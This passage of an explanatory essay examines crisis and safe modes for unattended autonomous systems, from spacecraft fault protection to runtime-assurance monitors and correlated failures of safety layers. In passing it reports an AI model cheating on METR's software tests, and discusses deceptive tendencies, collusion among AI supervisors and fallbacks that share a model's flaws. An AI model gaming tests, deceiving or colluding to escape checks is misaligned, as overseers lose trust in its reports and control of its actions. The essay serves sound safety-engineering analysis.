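# Why AI systems on long unattended missions need crisis modes, and what each design gives up

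## What it means to run a mission with no further input

A fully autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out its assigned mission with no further human input. Some systems run this way because nobody can reach them in time, and others because their designers want nobody to steer them. Either way, no operator can step in when something breaks. Engineers therefore often give such a system a crisis mode, whose commands override its ordinary behaviour. Designers disagree about whether this mode should stop the system and wait for help, keep the mission going, or let the system repair itself.

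NASA's Parker Solar Probe, for example, launched in August 2018 on a mission of 24 close passes around the Sun, the nearest within 4 million miles of the surface. A heat shield facing the Sun keeps most of the spacecraft in shadow. If the probe turned far enough for sunlight to reach the parts behind the shield, it would stop working within tens of seconds. A radio signal takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, so engineers would learn of the turn only after it had destroyed the spacecraft. During many of the passes the probe cannot contact the ground at all, as Jones, Fretz and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019).

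Normal operation is how a system pursues its mission when nothing is wrong. For Parker, this means pointing its shield, cooling its solar arrays and running its instruments. When light sensors at the edge of the shield's shadow detect too much stray sunlight, the spacecraft leaves normal operation and enters safe mode, which is a spacecraft's crisis mode. The condition that causes this change is the trigger. Recovery is the return from crisis mode to normal or reduced operation.

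Parker is fully autonomous for only part of each orbit, since engineers can send it commands when it is in contact. Definitions of autonomy also differ on whose input counts as outside input. NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for spacecraft that carry people, defines autonomy as the ability to operate independently of any system on Earth, which leaves the crew free to intervene. According to its rationale, the vehicle should also be able to make itself safe when the crew is absent or incapacitated. Full autonomy in the strict sense means no input from anyone, including the crew, for as long as it lasts.

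### Why designers remove human input

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) give two main reasons for letting a system decide for itself. Direct human control is infeasible in some places, such as the deep sea, space or a contaminated site. Other settings are too complex or too fast for a person to handle, such as automated stock trading, robot swarms and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. They add that an autonomous system can cost much less than a crewed one.

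Distance matters because of the time it adds to every exchange. Suppose that a fault leads to irreversible loss after a time *T*, that the system is at distance *d*, and that people on the ground need a time *D* to diagnose the fault and choose a command. With *c* for the speed of light, help from the ground can work only if

*T* > 2*d*/*c* + *D*

For Parker, the round trip 2*d*/*c* is about 16 minutes and *T* can be well under one minute, so the condition fails however quickly the engineers decide. It also fails when contact is lost altogether.

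Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, shows that a mission with a long communication delay can still rely on help from Earth. On 18 November 2026 the probe reached a distance of one light-day, so a command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24. Four days earlier the mission team had learned that an antenna in Canberra was still receiving the probe's carrier signal but no science or engineering data. Engineers suspect the onboard computer that formats the data, and according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (2026), NASA expects that finding the cause could take weeks or longer. The carrier signal indicates that the probe is still pointing its antenna at Earth and that its transmitter works. So far as anyone can tell, *T* is long, so the engineers have time to send questions and wait two days for each answer.

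A mission's schedule can set the deadline for responding to a fault. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* singles out events that offer only one chance and must happen at a specific time. Even if a fault shortly before such an event doesn't endanger the spacecraft, it leaves too little time to send a signal to Earth and receive a reply.

Astronauts have always been able to get help from Earth quickly, but a crew on the way to Mars would face the same problem. *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, counts 362 anomalies across the 11 crewed Apollo missions. It also counts 67 high-priority anomalies on the International Space Station between 2002 and 2019, 18 of which called for urgent diagnosis of a vehicle subsystem. Today more than 80 experts in 22 console disciplines stand ready to respond to a fault on the station.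 On the way to Mars, a signal may take up to 20 minutes each way, and a crew of about four would have to handle the first response. The paper applies that delay to the Apollo 13 accident. Mission Control would hear of the malfunction after 20 minutes, and it would take at least another 20 for any instruction to reach the crew. In the actual accident, ground operators were working on the problem within minutes.

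Events can move too fast for people to respond, even when they are nearby. Parker's solar arrays need constant adjustment as the probe moves through the corona, and nobody could make those adjustments from the ground. Johns Hopkins APL's *From Ice to Fire* quotes Lockwood, an engineer on the mission, as saying that a one-degree change in the angle of one wing would require 35 percent more cooling capacity. In collision avoidance between aircraft, the operator might be only a few miles away, and the main delay would be their reaction time.

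There can also be more systems than people can follow. The best recent figures are for AI agents, programs built on language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of coding agents at $2,400 in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Spending is an indirect measure of supervision, and heavy users may have other agents check the work. Still, one person probably could not read everything that much use produces in a day.

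It is difficult to measure how long an agent can usefully work unattended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. This measures task difficulty, not hours of unsupervised running. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and from 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR treats the model's cheating. METR considers none of the Sol values reliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR also concedes, in a passage that Witkin quotes in *Against the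 METR graph*, that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker on them where the work requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Autonomous and task-directed AI

In all of these cases, the absence of human input is a drawback that circumstances impose. AI theory also supplies an argument for choosing it, which depends on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of advanced AI, the Sovereign and the Genie. A Sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of long-term goals in the real world, while a Genie carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. *Task-directed AGI*, an article from the AI alignment wiki Arbital, develops the contrast for artificial general intelligence (AGI),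 meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's or greater.

In the version discussed on Arbital, a Genie receives a short-term objective, draws up a plan, and describes the plan and its probable consequences to its users. They check the description before the Genie acts, then review the outcome before making another request. The Genie can also ask them questions during a task. Its orders are bounded, so if someone asks it to paint one car pink, it should stop when one car is pink and gain nothing from painting more. A Sovereign, by contrast, works out for itself what would be good in the long run and does it.

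The argument for the Sovereign is moral hazard, which here means the temptation that control over a powerful system creates for the people who have it. Whoever gives a Genie its orders can give it a selfish or cruel one, so the temptation lasts as long as the Genie is in use. A Sovereign takes no orders after launch, so its makers face the temptation mainly during development, when, Arbital suggests, they may not yet have any special power over other people.

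Closing the channel to later orders prevents users from abusing the system, but it also prevents them from correcting it. It gives great weight to the choices of the people who set the goals at the start, and makes any selfishness in those choices permanent. The argument for closing the channel is therefore only as strong as the case that the goals will be right at launch. On that question, Arbital reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks Sovereigns may be impossibly hard to build in practice.

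### The case for keeping people within reach

If a system can ask questions as it works, its designers have to get less right at the start. Arbital's example is an order to cure cancer. The designers of a Genie would have to convey what counts as a cure, including that it must not kill the patients, and they could settle doubtful points as the work went on. The designers of a Sovereign would have to convey everything that people value. A Genie's powers can also be limited to what the task needs. Even so, by Arbital's estimate, the problem might only go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

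Asking helps only if the system recognises that it should ask. Arbital limits the Genie's main advantage to ambiguous situations that the system correctly identifies as ambiguous, so a Genie that is fully confident in a misreading of its orders will not ask.

One critic in the discussion beneath Arbital's article argues that a Genie needs human involvement in every medium-term and long-term decision, and expects this to become impractical quickly. The problem gets worse when people need advice from other AI systems to make those decisions, because those systems need human decisions too. He proposes a system that rarely consults a person and otherwise predicts what the person would have answered, then acts on the prediction. He claims that such a system fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the Genie it imitates would have failed as well.

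The reply in the same discussion accepts that prediction may work for some questions but disputes how far a system can rely on it. It should be much easier to build a system that avoids needless side effects and reports the large ones it expects than to build one that predicts human judgment so well that nobody has to check its predictions. Searching for plans that a person would approve is also risky, because the search may find one that the person would approve by mistake.

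Neither side won the exchange, but a system out of reach has a narrower choice than either side supposed. Nobody can answer its questions, so it has to act on a stored estimate of what its operators would want. Parker's safe mode is a very simple estimate of this kind. Before launch, engineers decided what they would order if sunlight struck the wrong part of the spacecraft, and they wrote that order into the software. An AI that predicts its operators' wishes would do the same job more flexibly, but it could go wrong in more ways.

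The contrast between Sovereign and Genie also combines two separate properties, whether a system receives direction from its operators and whose goals it serves. Full autonomy concerns only the first. A system can act on its own preferences and still take direction, because those preferences may refer to what people direct. An AI could, for instance, want its operators' considered instructions carried out, and act freely only where they have given none. (The disposition to accept correction or shutdown is known as corrigibility.) A system can also be cut off from direction without having goals of its own. Parker follows its engineers' instructions and has no long-term project of its own, yet on the far side of the Sun it is as cut off from them as any Sovereign would be.

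The current record of AI agents is a reason to keep a communication channel where one exists. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also vary widely with the work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. McTigue and colleagues reach a similar view about spacecraft. They argue that onboard AI cannot simply replicate the 600 years of combined experience that Mission Control's experts bring to a fault, and they want crews and machines to work as a team. Their paper predates the current generation of agents, and its pessimism about the technology may not last, but a mission that loses its radio link will still need another source for the knowledge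 those experts provide.

### The four parts of a crisis mode

Crisis modes do very different things, but each has a trigger, precedence over normal operation, a reduced set of functions, and an exit.

The trigger is a condition that a monitor can detect. Parker has nine triggers for its safe modes: seven concern heat and power, such as a low battery or a temperature out of range, one is a processor that resets too often, and one is the expiry of a timer that runs down when no command arrives from Earth. Most of these are symptoms. Jones and colleagues describe critical faults as ones that nobody has identified in advance and that the spacecraft does not diagnose in flight, so the monitor has to respond to the danger without knowing its cause. When the spacecraft can trace a fault to a subsystem, it deals with it there and stays in its operational mode. A trigger can also have stages. In the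 design set out in NASA's *Fault Management Peer Review* (2013), the first light on a sensor is a yellow warning, and the ordinary control software tries to turn the probe back. Safe mode starts only at a larger angle, the orange warning.

Precedence means that the crisis mode's commands override the mission's when the two conflict. In November 2010 Cassini, a NASA spacecraft in orbit around Saturn, put itself into safe mode nine days before a planned flyby of the moon Titan. Cook (2010) reports that the spacecraft suspended its flow of science data, and that engineers thought it was unlikely to resume full operations in time for the flyby.

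The reduced set of functions is what the system keeps running. Cassini continued to send data about its engineering and health. When Parker enters safe mode because of a heat or power fault, it switches off its instruments and does no science until it leaves that mode. *Protecting Against Faults in JPL Spacecraft* describes a general-purpose safe mode as a lower-power state that is safe and predictable. Besides helping the spacecraft survive, predictability makes a fault easier to diagnose, because engineers know what the rest of the spacecraft is doing.

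The exit is the rule for leaving the mode. A briefing on Parker's autonomy, from when the mission was called Solar Probe Plus, describes an automatic exit. Once a heat or power fault has cleared, the spacecraft moves up to the lowest operational level, with its instruments still off. When the battery has recovered, it moves up another level and resumes science. Cassini's exit depended on controllers on the ground, because the spacecraft entered safe mode for conditions that required them to act. A fully autonomous system cannot rely on controllers in this way unless its designers accept that it may wait indefinitely.

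### Two meanings of "safe"

Engineers use "safe" for a system that survives and also for a system that does not harm others. Parker's designers could treat the two alike because there is nobody near the Sun to hurt. In the severity scale that Jones and colleagues print, the worst category covers any failure that could cause serious injury, loss of life or loss of the spacecraft. The next category covers the loss of three or more mission objectives, so the scale ranks survival above the mission but does not rank the spacecraft against people.

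HR-39 calls for a crewed system to make itself safe "in order to keep the crew alive", but a safe vehicle can still fail to do that. McTigue and colleagues point out that on a seven-month journey from Earth, it would not have been enough to stabilize a damaged vehicle so that the mission could be aborted. The crew could run out of supplies even if the vehicle was safe by a spacecraft engineer's standard.

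The two meanings can also conflict. A drone with a failing engine might protect the people below by crashing into an empty field. A software agent might keep itself running through a fault at the expense of every other program on the same machine, and so pass a test of survival while doing harm. A crisis mode's specification must state whose safety the trigger protects, and whose comes first when the system cannot secure both.

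## Whether emergencies need a separate mode that takes precedence

A sufficiently capable controller could treat an emergency as one more condition to plan around during normal operation. It would detect a failing battery, weigh the danger against the value of its current task, and change its plan. Designers who add a separate crisis mode doubt that the controller would do this reliably in an emergency.

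### Four reasons for a separate mode

The normal controller may itself have failed. If a program hangs, corrupts its memory or misreads a sensor, its own report that all is well can't be trusted, and only something outside it can act. Long missions make such a failure more likely. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha, uses the standard reliability formula, *R*(*t*) = *e*^(−*λt*), for the probability that a system with a constant failure rate *λ* works throughout a mission of length *t*. A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has about a 0.016% chance of running for a year without failing, while one that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has about a 92% chance. A constant rate suits random hardware faults better than software errors, which can have no effect for years and then cause a failure every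 time a certain condition arises.

Even a controller that is working properly may not have enough time to deliberate. A car travelling at 20 m/s reaches an obstacle 40 m away in two seconds, and a planner that compares many routes could take most of that time. If engineers have chosen a response in advance, the car can carry it out without comparing routes.

Mission goals also compete with survival. Suppose a controller scores its plans by expected value, with a flyby worth 100 points and the loss of the spacecraft worth minus 10,000. If it estimates the risk of loss at 0.5%, the expected penalty is 50 points and it goes ahead. If the true risk is 2%, the expected penalty is 200 points and it should have turned away. A rule that puts survival first prevents the controller from making this trade based on its own risk estimate. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, similarly distinguishes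 critical properties, which require that some condition is never violated, from best-effort properties such as the efficient use of resources.

Survival doesn't always come first, however. NASA recommends that fault protection normally put a spacecraft into a safe state it can hold for a reasonable period, typically two weeks. But during a critical event, the main purpose of fault protection is to complete the event. Designers therefore have to rank the goals for each phase of a mission, as well as decide that the crisis mode outranks normal operation.

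The remaining reason is that engineers can verify a small fallback controller but not the full system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that critical computer-controlled systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish this, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning at present, so they propose trusting it as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems. An automatic train shuttle, one of Sifakis's examples, usually works this way. A fixed controller ensures safety, while commands computed during the journey adapt the service to the load and to passengers' comfort.

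These reasons support different designs. When time is short, the system needs to respond quickly, but a routine inside the normal controller could do that. The normal planner could also apply a strict ranking of goals. The main reasons for a separate component that can override the controller are that the controller may have failed and that a complex controller is hard to verify.

### Interrupts and alarms in theories of mind

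In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, treats the human central nervous system as a processor that can do only a few things at once. It can still serve many needs by queuing them, so that a new goal waits until work on the current one ends. A queue is enough if the needs take up a small share of the available time and arise early enough to be met. Hunger, for instance, has to begin while the body still has enough reserves to last through the search for food. A queue fails when something in the environment has to be dealt with before the current task is over.

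Simon's model already contains a time limit, which he calls impatience. A routine stops after a certain time and may use the best option it has found so far. This doesn't solve the problem of emergencies, because the limit is tied to the task and a flying stone can arrive before it expires.

He therefore adds an interrupt system. Some processing must run almost continuously to notice conditions that require an interruption, and the noticing program must be able to set other programs aside when an urgent need arises. The system may later resume those programs or abandon them. These provisions correspond closely to the trigger, precedence and exit of a crisis mode.

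In Simon's theory, the noticing program can share a single processor with ordinary work as long as it gets frequent turns. This is enough for external dangers, but if the processor hangs, the noticing stops too. Protecting against a failed controller requires another safeguard, such as a monitor on separate hardware or a timer that the controller cannot stop.

Simon observes that an intense stimulus that persists may also keep interrupting the response to it, so that no organized response begins. A spacecraft would have the same problem if its emergency trigger kept firing during recovery.

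The philosopher Aaron Sloman applied similar reasoning to robots. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), he recalls an argument he and Monica Croucher made in 1981 that intelligent robots with limited resources in fast-changing surroundings would need mechanisms that could produce emotional states, in which one process interrupts or changes another. The interrupting process has to be fast, so it is often "relatively stupid". Sloman considers the disruptive states a possible side effect of useful mechanisms, and says they can interfere with sensible decisions. He objects to readers who took the argument to mean that intelligence requires emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group Sloman and Croucher's theory with Simon's, as theories in which emotions arise as disturbances that accompany interruptions.

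*Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) describes an architecture that combines layers for reacting, deliberating and managing the system's own thinking with one or more global alarm systems. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) describes an alarm as a module that is always on and normally only monitors. When it detects an emergency, it can change the behaviour of many other modules at once, so that the system freezes, flees, slows down or examines its options more thoroughly. Alarms that must act very quickly depend on pattern recognition, and crude patterns produce false alarms and miss real dangers. Another part of the system therefore has to control when an alarm may interrupt.

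Simon supports his theory with some evidence about the brain, but both men argue mainly from what a system with limited capacity would need. Their argument is weaker for a fast processor in calm surroundings, and Simon accepts that a slow queue is adequate in a mild environment.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

The Simplex architecture divides labour in a similar way, although its original purpose was to make upgrades safe. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, present it as a technology from Carnegie Mellon University for changing control software while the system is running. Sha gave the general principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes an architecture that switches between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. This keeps the safety of the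 first and adds the features of the second.

For example, suppose a new sorting program is very fast but occasionally wrong. A checker tests whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the test or takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the original list. The user always gets a correct list, and engineers have to verify only the checker, the switch between programs and the slow program.

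A car can't return to its original input after a mistake. A controller for a physical system therefore has to check an action before it takes effect, and the test is whether the fallback could still rescue the system afterwards. This is runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the parts of a Simplex system, which work together in a repeating cycle:

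1. Sensors report the state of the vehicle or machine.
2. The normal controller proposes an action, and the fallback controller computes its own.
3. A monitor predicts where the proposed action would lead and compares the result with the safety boundary.
4. The decision logic passes on the proposed action if it stays within the boundary, and otherwise the fallback's action.

The decision logic also needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched system returns to the normal controller as soon as the danger clears. It may then switch rapidly back and forth, which can wear out the machinery. A latched system leaves the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the end of a fixed period or, if someone can be reached, a person's approval. A latch gives the response time to finish, which a persistent stimulus prevents in Simon's account.

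Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety check does not become harder to verify as the normal controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they change that controller. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to existing confidence in the normal controller, not to make up for having none.

### The recoverable set

A system can be within its safety limits and still be beyond help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. They separate the constraint set, *A*, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at present, from the smaller set of states in which a given controller can keep the system for good. For the fallback controller, that smaller set is the recoverable set:

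*R* = { *x* : if the fallback takes over in state *x*, the system stays in *A* at all later times }

The recoverable set depends on both the machine and the particular fallback, so better brakes and better braking software both enlarge it. The largest set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel, and a simple fallback usually covers only part of it.

The switching rule uses this set. Let *F*(*x*, *u*, *w*) be the next state when the system is in state *x*, takes action *u* and meets a disturbance *w*, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. The monitor permits the normal controller's action *u* only if

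*F*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *R* for every disturbance *w* that could occur

The monitor's rule permits an action only if the next state will be in *R*. Otherwise the fallback acts, and it keeps the system in *R* provided that engineers allowed for the same disturbances when they computed the set. Since this holds at every step, a system that starts in *R* never leaves it.

This argument holds whether the normal controller is a person, a neural network or a random number generator. But it requires sensors that report the true state and a list that includes every disturbance the system will meet. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model.

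Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, or the monitor can test individual states during operation by simulating the fallback until the system reaches a condition already known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft flying in circles. The advance calculation can become intractable for a complex machine. Simulation works better for complex machines, but its predictions may become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

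### A braking example

Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The fallback brakes at a constant rate *a*, and a delay *τ* passes between the decision to override and the moment the brakes take hold. The car can stop in time only if its distance from the obstacle is at least

*d* = *vτ* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², the car travels 10 m before braking begins and another 40 m before it stops, so the override must act when the obstacle is 50 m away. If the fallback can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop once braking begins, and the override must act at 90 m.

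A weaker fallback therefore restricts normal operation, even if an emergency never occurs. If the car's sensors can see only 50 m ahead, it may drive at 20 m/s with the stronger fallback but only about 14.6 m/s with the weaker one. Uncertainty has the same effect. If the road might be wet and the brakes might deliver anything from 2.5 to 5 m/s², the rule must use 2.5 m/s².

The rule applies to actions as well as positions. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s, and the car, with the stronger brakes, is 53 m from the obstacle. If the normal controller commands a constant speed, the car will be 51 m away at the next check and will need 50 m to stop, so the monitor permits the action. If the controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car will be just under 51 m away and will need more than 51 m to stop, so the monitor blocks the action and the fallback applies the brakes.

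Hobbs and colleagues also describe a gentler form of runtime assurance, the active set invariance filter, which picks the safe action closest to the normal controller's command instead of switching to a fallback. In this car, a filter would reduce the acceleration from 3 m/s² to about 2.2 m/s², just low enough to keep the next state recoverable. It therefore takes precedence over the normal controller without being a separate mode. It intervenes more smoothly than a switch but requires more computation. It also assumes that the normal controller's commands are worth approximating. If that controller has failed, a filter could keep an unattended system safe at the edge of its limits indefinitely without starting a recovery.

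### The argument for integrated control

Some engineers see fault handling as part of ordinary control. A controller is meant to keep a system on course when conditions change, and they count a stuck valve as a change in conditions, just like a headwind. They therefore think the controller with the most information about the system should handle both.

What counts as a fault depends partly on the system's design. In a 2008 paper, Robert Rasmussen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory set out principles for protecting spacecraft from faults, and the web page *Fault Protection* recommends the paper to software engineers in general. In *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals Notes*, a reader's notes on the paper, noodley (2011) distinguishes variations, which are changes in behaviour within the system's design, from faults, which are departures from its intended function. Noodley then asks whether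 a change of architecture could turn faults into variations, and whether hardware failures become variations when a system is large enough for them to happen often. For example, a data centre with many thousands of disks can lose one and carry on without any emergency. A designer who follows this reasoning would make normal operation handle so many failures that a crisis mode had little left to do.

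Simon's account of learning supports the same conclusion. As people learn, they build more of the necessary conditions into their ordinary behaviour and need fewer interruptions. An inexperienced cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. A skilled cyclist rarely needs to, because keeping balance has become part of the program for talking while cycling.

A separate layer can also create conflicts. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. If a separate module handles each danger, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in the process. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both. A fallback action that is usually safe can also be harmful in some situations. A robot attached to another one may damage it by moving suddenly, and the F-16's automatic ground-collision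 system must not activate during aerial refuelling. To avoid such mistakes, the fallback needs a good deal of information about what the rest of the system is doing.

The two layers also duplicate logic, since each needs an estimate of the system's state and a model of how the system responds. If engineers update one model and forget the other, the layers may disagree about whether there is an emergency. A fallback that runs only in emergencies is rarely used, so it may first be needed in conditions that nobody has tested.

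Accidents give this objection some weight. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that failures in complex systems often come from unforeseen interactions between components that each work as specified. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false sensor readings. A new layer that can override the others adds interactions for engineers to foresee.

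### What integration leaves unprotected

Sloman argues that a single controller for all circumstances becomes very complex and hard to divide into modules, and that it is often much simpler to add a mechanism that monitors the existing controller and changes its behaviour. A set of specialized modules also benefits from a mechanism above them that decides when to switch. Without one, each module would have to keep testing whether it should continue and, if not, which module should take over, a design Sloman considers more wasteful and more prone to error. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, also favour separation as a way to limit complexity.

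Integration also has drawbacks. A combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft finds better manoeuvres than separate systems would, but Hobbs and colleagues report a large increase in cost and schedule. Separate modules are easier to verify one by one, although more depends on the component that chooses between them. If fault handling is spread throughout the normal controller, every upgrade to that controller can affect safety, so engineers have to re-examine all of it.

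The complaint about rarely used code applies to integrated controllers as well. A routine for handling a stuck valve runs only when a valve sticks, whether engineers put it in the main controller or in a separate fallback mode. A small fallback mode at least has fewer routines to test.

The main argument for a separate mode is that an integrated controller can handle a fault only if it is still working. Extending normal operation to cover emergencies helps with faults that designers foresaw, but it adds code that may itself fail. It does not help when the controller has hung or has incorrect information about its surroundings.

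Many systems can use both approaches, as the Parker Solar Probe does. The objection is persuasive for foreseen and diagnosable faults, which a good controller should handle without entering an emergency mode. Faults that are unforeseen or can't be diagnosed still need a fallback, and it has to stay simple. Each time engineers resolve a conflict by giving the fallback more knowledge of the system, they make it larger, and if it becomes as complex as the normal controller, it is no longer easier to verify.

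### Whether the two layers fail together

A fallback is useful only if it works when the normal controller doesn't. Suppose each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of cases. If the failures are fully correlated, both fail in 1% of cases, and the fallback adds no protection.

For intermediate cases, let *p* be the failure rate of each layer and *ρ* the correlation between their failures, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The probability that both fail is

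*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1% and *ρ* at 0.1, this comes to about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent layers. The fallback fails 1% of the time overall but about 11% of the time when the normal controller has already failed. Tests under ordinary conditions would show the 1% rate and so understate how often a crisis mode fails when it is needed.

Adding safety layers helps much less if they share a weakness. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures are perfectly correlated, which is as often as a single technique would fail.

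Independence matters less when the fallback is very reliable. Two layers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so a fallback that fails once in a million cases limits joint failures to that rate, however closely the failures are correlated. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo similarly concludes that dividing resources among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture, and that the key is a simple and reliable core that performs the critical functions. But the one-in-a-million figure has to cover the rare situations in which the normal controller fails, and those are the hardest to test.

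Layers can be connected in ways that a system diagram doesn't show, such as by sharing a power supply, a clock or a sensor. A self-driving car's guard has to know where other vehicles are, which Bloomfield and Rushby note is difficult without machine learning. If the guard uses the same vision system as the normal controller, both may miss the same pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a guard that uses machine learning should have simpler or different guards of its own, ending in conventionally engineered ones.

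Having several monitors doesn't remove the problem. Sloman describes a design by Catriona Kennedy in which monitors watch a computer system for intruders and also watch one another. Each can restore the original code of a damaged module, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once to avoid detection. A flaw that every monitor shares could also disable them all at once, even without an intruder.

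Dung and Mai examine how far such overlap exists among techniques for aligning AI systems, that is, for ensuring that they do not cause harm. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current methods of training. One trains a model on human ratings of its output, another on ratings by an AI that follows written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to

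- very high or suddenly increasing capabilities
- deception that emerges early in training
- harmful behaviour that spreads after training on a narrow task
- tasks whose results are no easier to judge than to produce
- lessons that the model extends to new situations in dangerous ways.

The two techniques that use AI supervision are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to the training process that all three share. Other pairs overlap less, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. The only weakness Dung and Mai clearly assign to both in their comparison is that a model may extend its training to new situations in dangerous ways.

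The study is a theoretical analysis, which its authors call highly exploratory, and it contains no measured failure rates. The number of shared weaknesses is not an estimate of *ρ*, because two techniques that might fail under the same condition need not fail in the same cases. The study also concerns training methods, whereas a fallback controller acts during operation. Still, it gives designers a reason to ask for evidence of independence before multiplying two small failure rates.

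### When the fallback is the same model

Independence is the biggest concern when a language model runs the mission and a second copy of it, with more cautious instructions, serves as the fallback. How much protection the copy adds depends on what caused the failure. If the first copy is stuck in a loop or has filled its working memory with false information, a copy with a clean memory may well succeed. But if the fault lies in the model's weights, the numerical values that training produced, the second copy has it too. It may misread the same instruction in the same way, and if training has given the model a tendency to deceive, cautious instructions may not remove it.

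Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, and half of the first copy's failures come from its weights and always recur in the second copy, while the other half are independent. Both copies then fail together in about 0.5% of cases, so the second copy prevents about half of the failures. An independent fallback with the same failure rate would prevent 99% of them.

Giving the crisis mode different instructions may make it less likely to fail in the same way as the normal mode, because stopping safely is often easier than completing the mission. The fallback can also be a fixed program that closes the agent's connections and saves its work without using the model. Such a program cannot share an error in the model's weights, though it may fail for other reasons.

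The model could still propose recovery actions if something simpler checks them. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program searches for a safe path and a monitor tests each path before the system relies on it. If the program fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed the test. The monitor then has to be independent of the model and have its own way to predict each action's effects.

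## Stopping, surviving and waiting for help

The simplest crisis mode switches off whatever the system can survive without, keeps power, temperature and communication within safe limits, and leaves people to diagnose the problem. Spacecraft have used safe modes like this for decades, with engineers on Earth to bring them out.

### The case for doing little

Parker's triggers illustrate that a system can stop safely without knowing what went wrong. A low battery could result from a damaged solar panel, a heater that won't switch off or a bad command. Cutting the load and turning the panels toward the Sun helps in each case. But a repair helps only if the diagnosis is right, and the wrong repair can add a second fault.

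Stopping also lets people use knowledge that nobody had at launch and that the onboard computer therefore lacks. They can reproduce the fault on a test model, consult the engineers who built the failed part and write new software.

A rough rule compares this with an immediate repair by the system itself. Let *w* be the fraction of the remaining mission that waiting uses up, and *r* the probability that the system is lost while it waits or while people repair it. Let *q* be the probability that its own repair would destroy it. If the repair would otherwise restore the mission at once, and all three values are small, stopping is the better choice when

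*w* + *r* < *q*

Suppose a mission has five years left and people need two days to deal with a fault. Then *w* is about 0.1%. If the wait itself is safe, stopping is better whenever the system's own repair would be fatal more than about once in 900 attempts. Designers would struggle to show that a repair program is safer than that for faults nobody foresaw.

The argument holds only if both terms on the left stay small. If nobody ever answers, *w* approaches 1, because the system waits for the rest of its mission. If the stopped state is dangerous, *r* may be large.

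### A spacecraft's entry, wait and exit

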